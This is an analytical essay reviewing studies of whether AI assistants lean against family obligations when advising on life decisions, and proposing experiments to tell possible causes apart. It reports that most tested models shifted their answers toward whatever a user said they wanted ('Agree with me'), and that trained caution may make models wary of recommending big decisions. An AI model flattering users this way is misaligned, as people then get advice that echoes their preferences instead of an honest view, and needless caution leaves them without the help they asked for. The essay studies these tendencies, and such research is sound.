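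"Individualist" also covers advice that has little to do with putting oneself first. In one dilemma, a doctor has recommended therapy to a user with severe anxiety, but the user's family says that seeking help would be shameful. Telling the user to see the therapist is ordinary medical advice. In another, a relative is seriously harming people outside the family, and telling the user to go to the police protects strangers. A judge could reasonably score both answers as individualist because they go against the family.

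One judge also scored how strongly each answer promoted personal autonomy, and the average was about 4.6 out of 5. An answer can score high without counting against family obligations. An assistant that told the woman with the spare room that the decision was hers, and that wanting her father at home was reason enough, would promote her autonomy and support her commitment. The same judge gave an average of 2.77 for family orientation, which Jeripity Venkata interprets as playing down family duty. But the judge's instructions define the scale only by labelling 1 as collectivist and 5 as individualist, so 2.77 could equally mean a slight lean towards the family.

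### Questions about having children

In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) asked five models 100 questions about major decisions, 20 of them about having children. In one question, a user who believed that a child would bring "immense joy" asked whether to start trying now. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was safe. On the questions about children, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 95 percent and the other four models scored 100 percent.

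These scores mostly show that the models avoided telling people what to do. Cahyono and Subramanian based their definition of safety on non-directive counselling, in which a counsellor helps clients explore their own thoughts without recommending a course of action. The judge counted open questions, neutral ways of looking at the problem and limited factual information as safe, but counted presenting one option as the only correct one as unsafe. Elsewhere in the test, Claude lost marks for telling a user to leave a clearly abusive partner, which many people would call good advice.

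An answer can pass this test and still influence a couple. Five open questions about money, sleep and careers would leave a different impression from five about what the couple enjoy doing with their nieces. The judge was told to look for biased steering only if it reflected prejudices about things like race or gender.

In the Institute for Family Studies' *What Do Bots Think About Marriage?*, data science consultant Bradford Tuckfield describes asking GPT-3, a much older model than today's assistants, what to consider when deciding how many children to have. It listed age, financial stability, relationship status, health, desired lifestyle and the number of children wanted. He calls this approach "highly-cautious, effectively anti-natalist" because most of the items are reasons to have fewer children. He would have liked it to mention the joy of holding a new baby, or the support that siblings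 give one another.

He is right that the list leaves out the rewards of having children. But most of its items could count for or against having a child. Thinking about her age, for example, may lead a 38-year-old to start sooner. A single answer from GPT-3 is also no evidence about present assistants. His article is more useful for suggesting a measure, the number of considerations an assistant raises in favor of having a child compared with the number against.

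Cahyono and Subramanian also tested how the models respond when users push back. The models first chose an answer on a scale from "yes" to "no", with "need more information" in the middle. When a user said "I don't want to do it. Agree with me", almost all the models moved towards "no", and some did so more than 70 percent of the time. Most also moved towards "yes" when users said they wanted to go ahead, though o4-mini was fairly stable throughout.

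If newer assistants behave similarly, the advice the woman gets will depend partly on how she asks. The assistant will probably support her whether she says she has decided to take her father in or says she can't face it. The assistant's own leaning, if it has one, would then matter most to people who are undecided or who hide their preference to get an honest opinion.

### Whether models give weight to relationships

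An assistant could also give too little weight to family obligations by treating a user's father much like anyone else's. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, ran a related test on 22 models. They began with dilemmas in which a person can break a moral rule for some benefit, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then changed one feature at a time by spelling out the good consequences of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with someone close, such as the user's family.

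All three changes made nearly every model more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the consequences had the largest effect on most models. Among the 132 people who took a similar survey, making the person at risk a relative or friend had the largest effect, raising their willingness to break the rule by 12 points, compared with 8 points for spelling out the consequences.

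This fits the worry that assistants will weigh outcomes where a daughter would say "because he's my father". But the difference among people is small and comes from only 20 scenarios, whereas the models answered several hundred. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception and responded more to emotion and relationships. Smuggling medicine for one's child also differs greatly from moving a parent into the spare room. The woman would break no rule either way, and she is deciding how much of her own life to give up, which these dilemmas don't cover.

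### Three explanations for a lean

If assistants do lean away from family obligations, one possible cause is that training has taught them to pursue users' well-being, whatever the published documents say. For example, people may give higher ratings to answers that make them feel better, and developers may train on those ratings. This explanation fits much of what Jeripity Venkata found. An assistant aiming at a user's happiness might well tell her that she can leave a degree she hates, refuse a match she feels nothing for, and avoid a fight with a manager who could ruin her career.

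Jeripity Venkata prefers a cultural explanation. Much of the advice in English-language training text, such as self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts, is individualist. Many of the people who rate models' answers during training also come from individualist societies, and may find answers more helpful when they affirm the user's autonomy. In Claude's case, Jeripity Venkata adds, Anthropic deliberately trained the model on principles that include individual autonomy. The advice about managers is harder to explain this way, but it could reflect the workplace guides in the training text, which typically tell employees to work within the hierarchy.

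The models also gave different advice to users from different countries. When users wrote in their local language, adding a sentence that named their country lowered the average score from 3.94 to 3.74, making the advice slightly more collectivist. This suggests that models draw on what they have learned about each culture. The advice could still be aimed at well-being, because defying one's family may reduce happiness more in some countries than in others.

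The remaining explanation is caution. An assistant may hesitate to encourage irreversible decisions, such as having a child. Developers can write such caution into a system's instructions. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), for example, an AI edited replies to people seeking well-being advice, and researchers told it never to recommend risky actions such as changing medication or skipping meals. Rules like these may be sensible for medication, but a model trained on many of them might become wary of big decisions in general.

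Cahyono and Subramanian found some support for this. When users asked for a clear decision or asked whether the model was sure, the models moved towards "no" more often than towards "yes". But answering "no" to a user who asks whether to have a child favours declining a commitment, while answering "no" to one who asks whether to break up with a partner favours keeping one. A general shift towards "no" therefore looks more like wariness of change than dislike of obligations. Caution also explains why models might advise against confronting a manager, but not why they would tell unhappy spouses that they have no obligation to stay.

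All three causes could contribute, and the existing tests can't separate them because each dilemma changes several things at once. In the dilemma about the student who hates their degree, leaving would make the student happier, but it would also defy the family and involve a risk.

### An experiment to tell them apart

A better test would start with one question and change one feature at a time. Suppose the woman tells an assistant that she is thinking of taking her father in and that, according to a reliable forecast, doing so would lower her life satisfaction by half a point. The researchers then make three changes, and each explanation predicts a different response.

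| Change to her question | Well-being target | Individualist training | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast is a gain of half a point | Much more support for her plan | Little change | Little change |
| She would give up the same time and money to write a novel | Little change | More support for her plan | Little change |
| Her father already lives with her, and she is thinking of moving him out | Little change | Little change | More support for keeping him at home |

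The forecast has to stay the same in the second and third versions, or the assistant might assume that writing a novel is more enjoyable than caring. Researchers should repeat each version in many wordings, because a single word such as "suffocated" could change the answer. If an assistant favoured the spare room in 30 of 100 wordings when the forecast was a loss and in 80 when it was a gain, and the other changes made little difference, that would suggest that its advice depends mainly on well-being.

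It would not show that the assistant was a maximizer, since any sensible adviser would give some weight to a happiness forecast. To test whether it is one, the woman could add that she has known about the expected loss for weeks and accepts it. An assistant that serves her aims should then help her carry out the plan, while a maximizer would keep favouring the care home unless it expected her acceptance to make her happier.

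Many assistants avoid making recommendations, so counting recommendations would miss much of the assistants' influence. Researchers should also record which options the assistant mentions, in what order, and how many advantages and drawbacks it gives for each. People from the user's country should score the answers without knowing which version of the question the assistant answered.

Developers could also compare a model before and after it learns from human ratings. If it already leaned against having children before the ratings, the lean probably came from the training text. If the lean appeared only afterwards, that would suggest it came from the ratings or the developer's principles. Developers could also try adjusting the model's caution directly. Cahyono and Subramanian found a pattern of internal activity in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that distinguished high-stakes questions from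 low-stakes ones. Strengthening the pattern made the model's answers more hesitant, and weakening it made them more direct. If weakening it also removed a lean against having children, caution would be the likely cause. The method is still crude, however. When asked whether to stretch or go for a walk, the model with the strengthened pattern gave advice about buying a laptop.

These experiments would explain what assistants write, but not what people do after reading it. To learn that, researchers would need to recruit people who are really deciding whether to take in a parent, and randomly assign them to an ordinary assistant, one adjusted to favour neither choice, or a plain list of options and local services. They would then record what each family chose and interview both the carer and the parent for several years. Six weeks, the length of the Flourish trial, would be too short, because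 much of the burden of caring for someone with dementia comes later.
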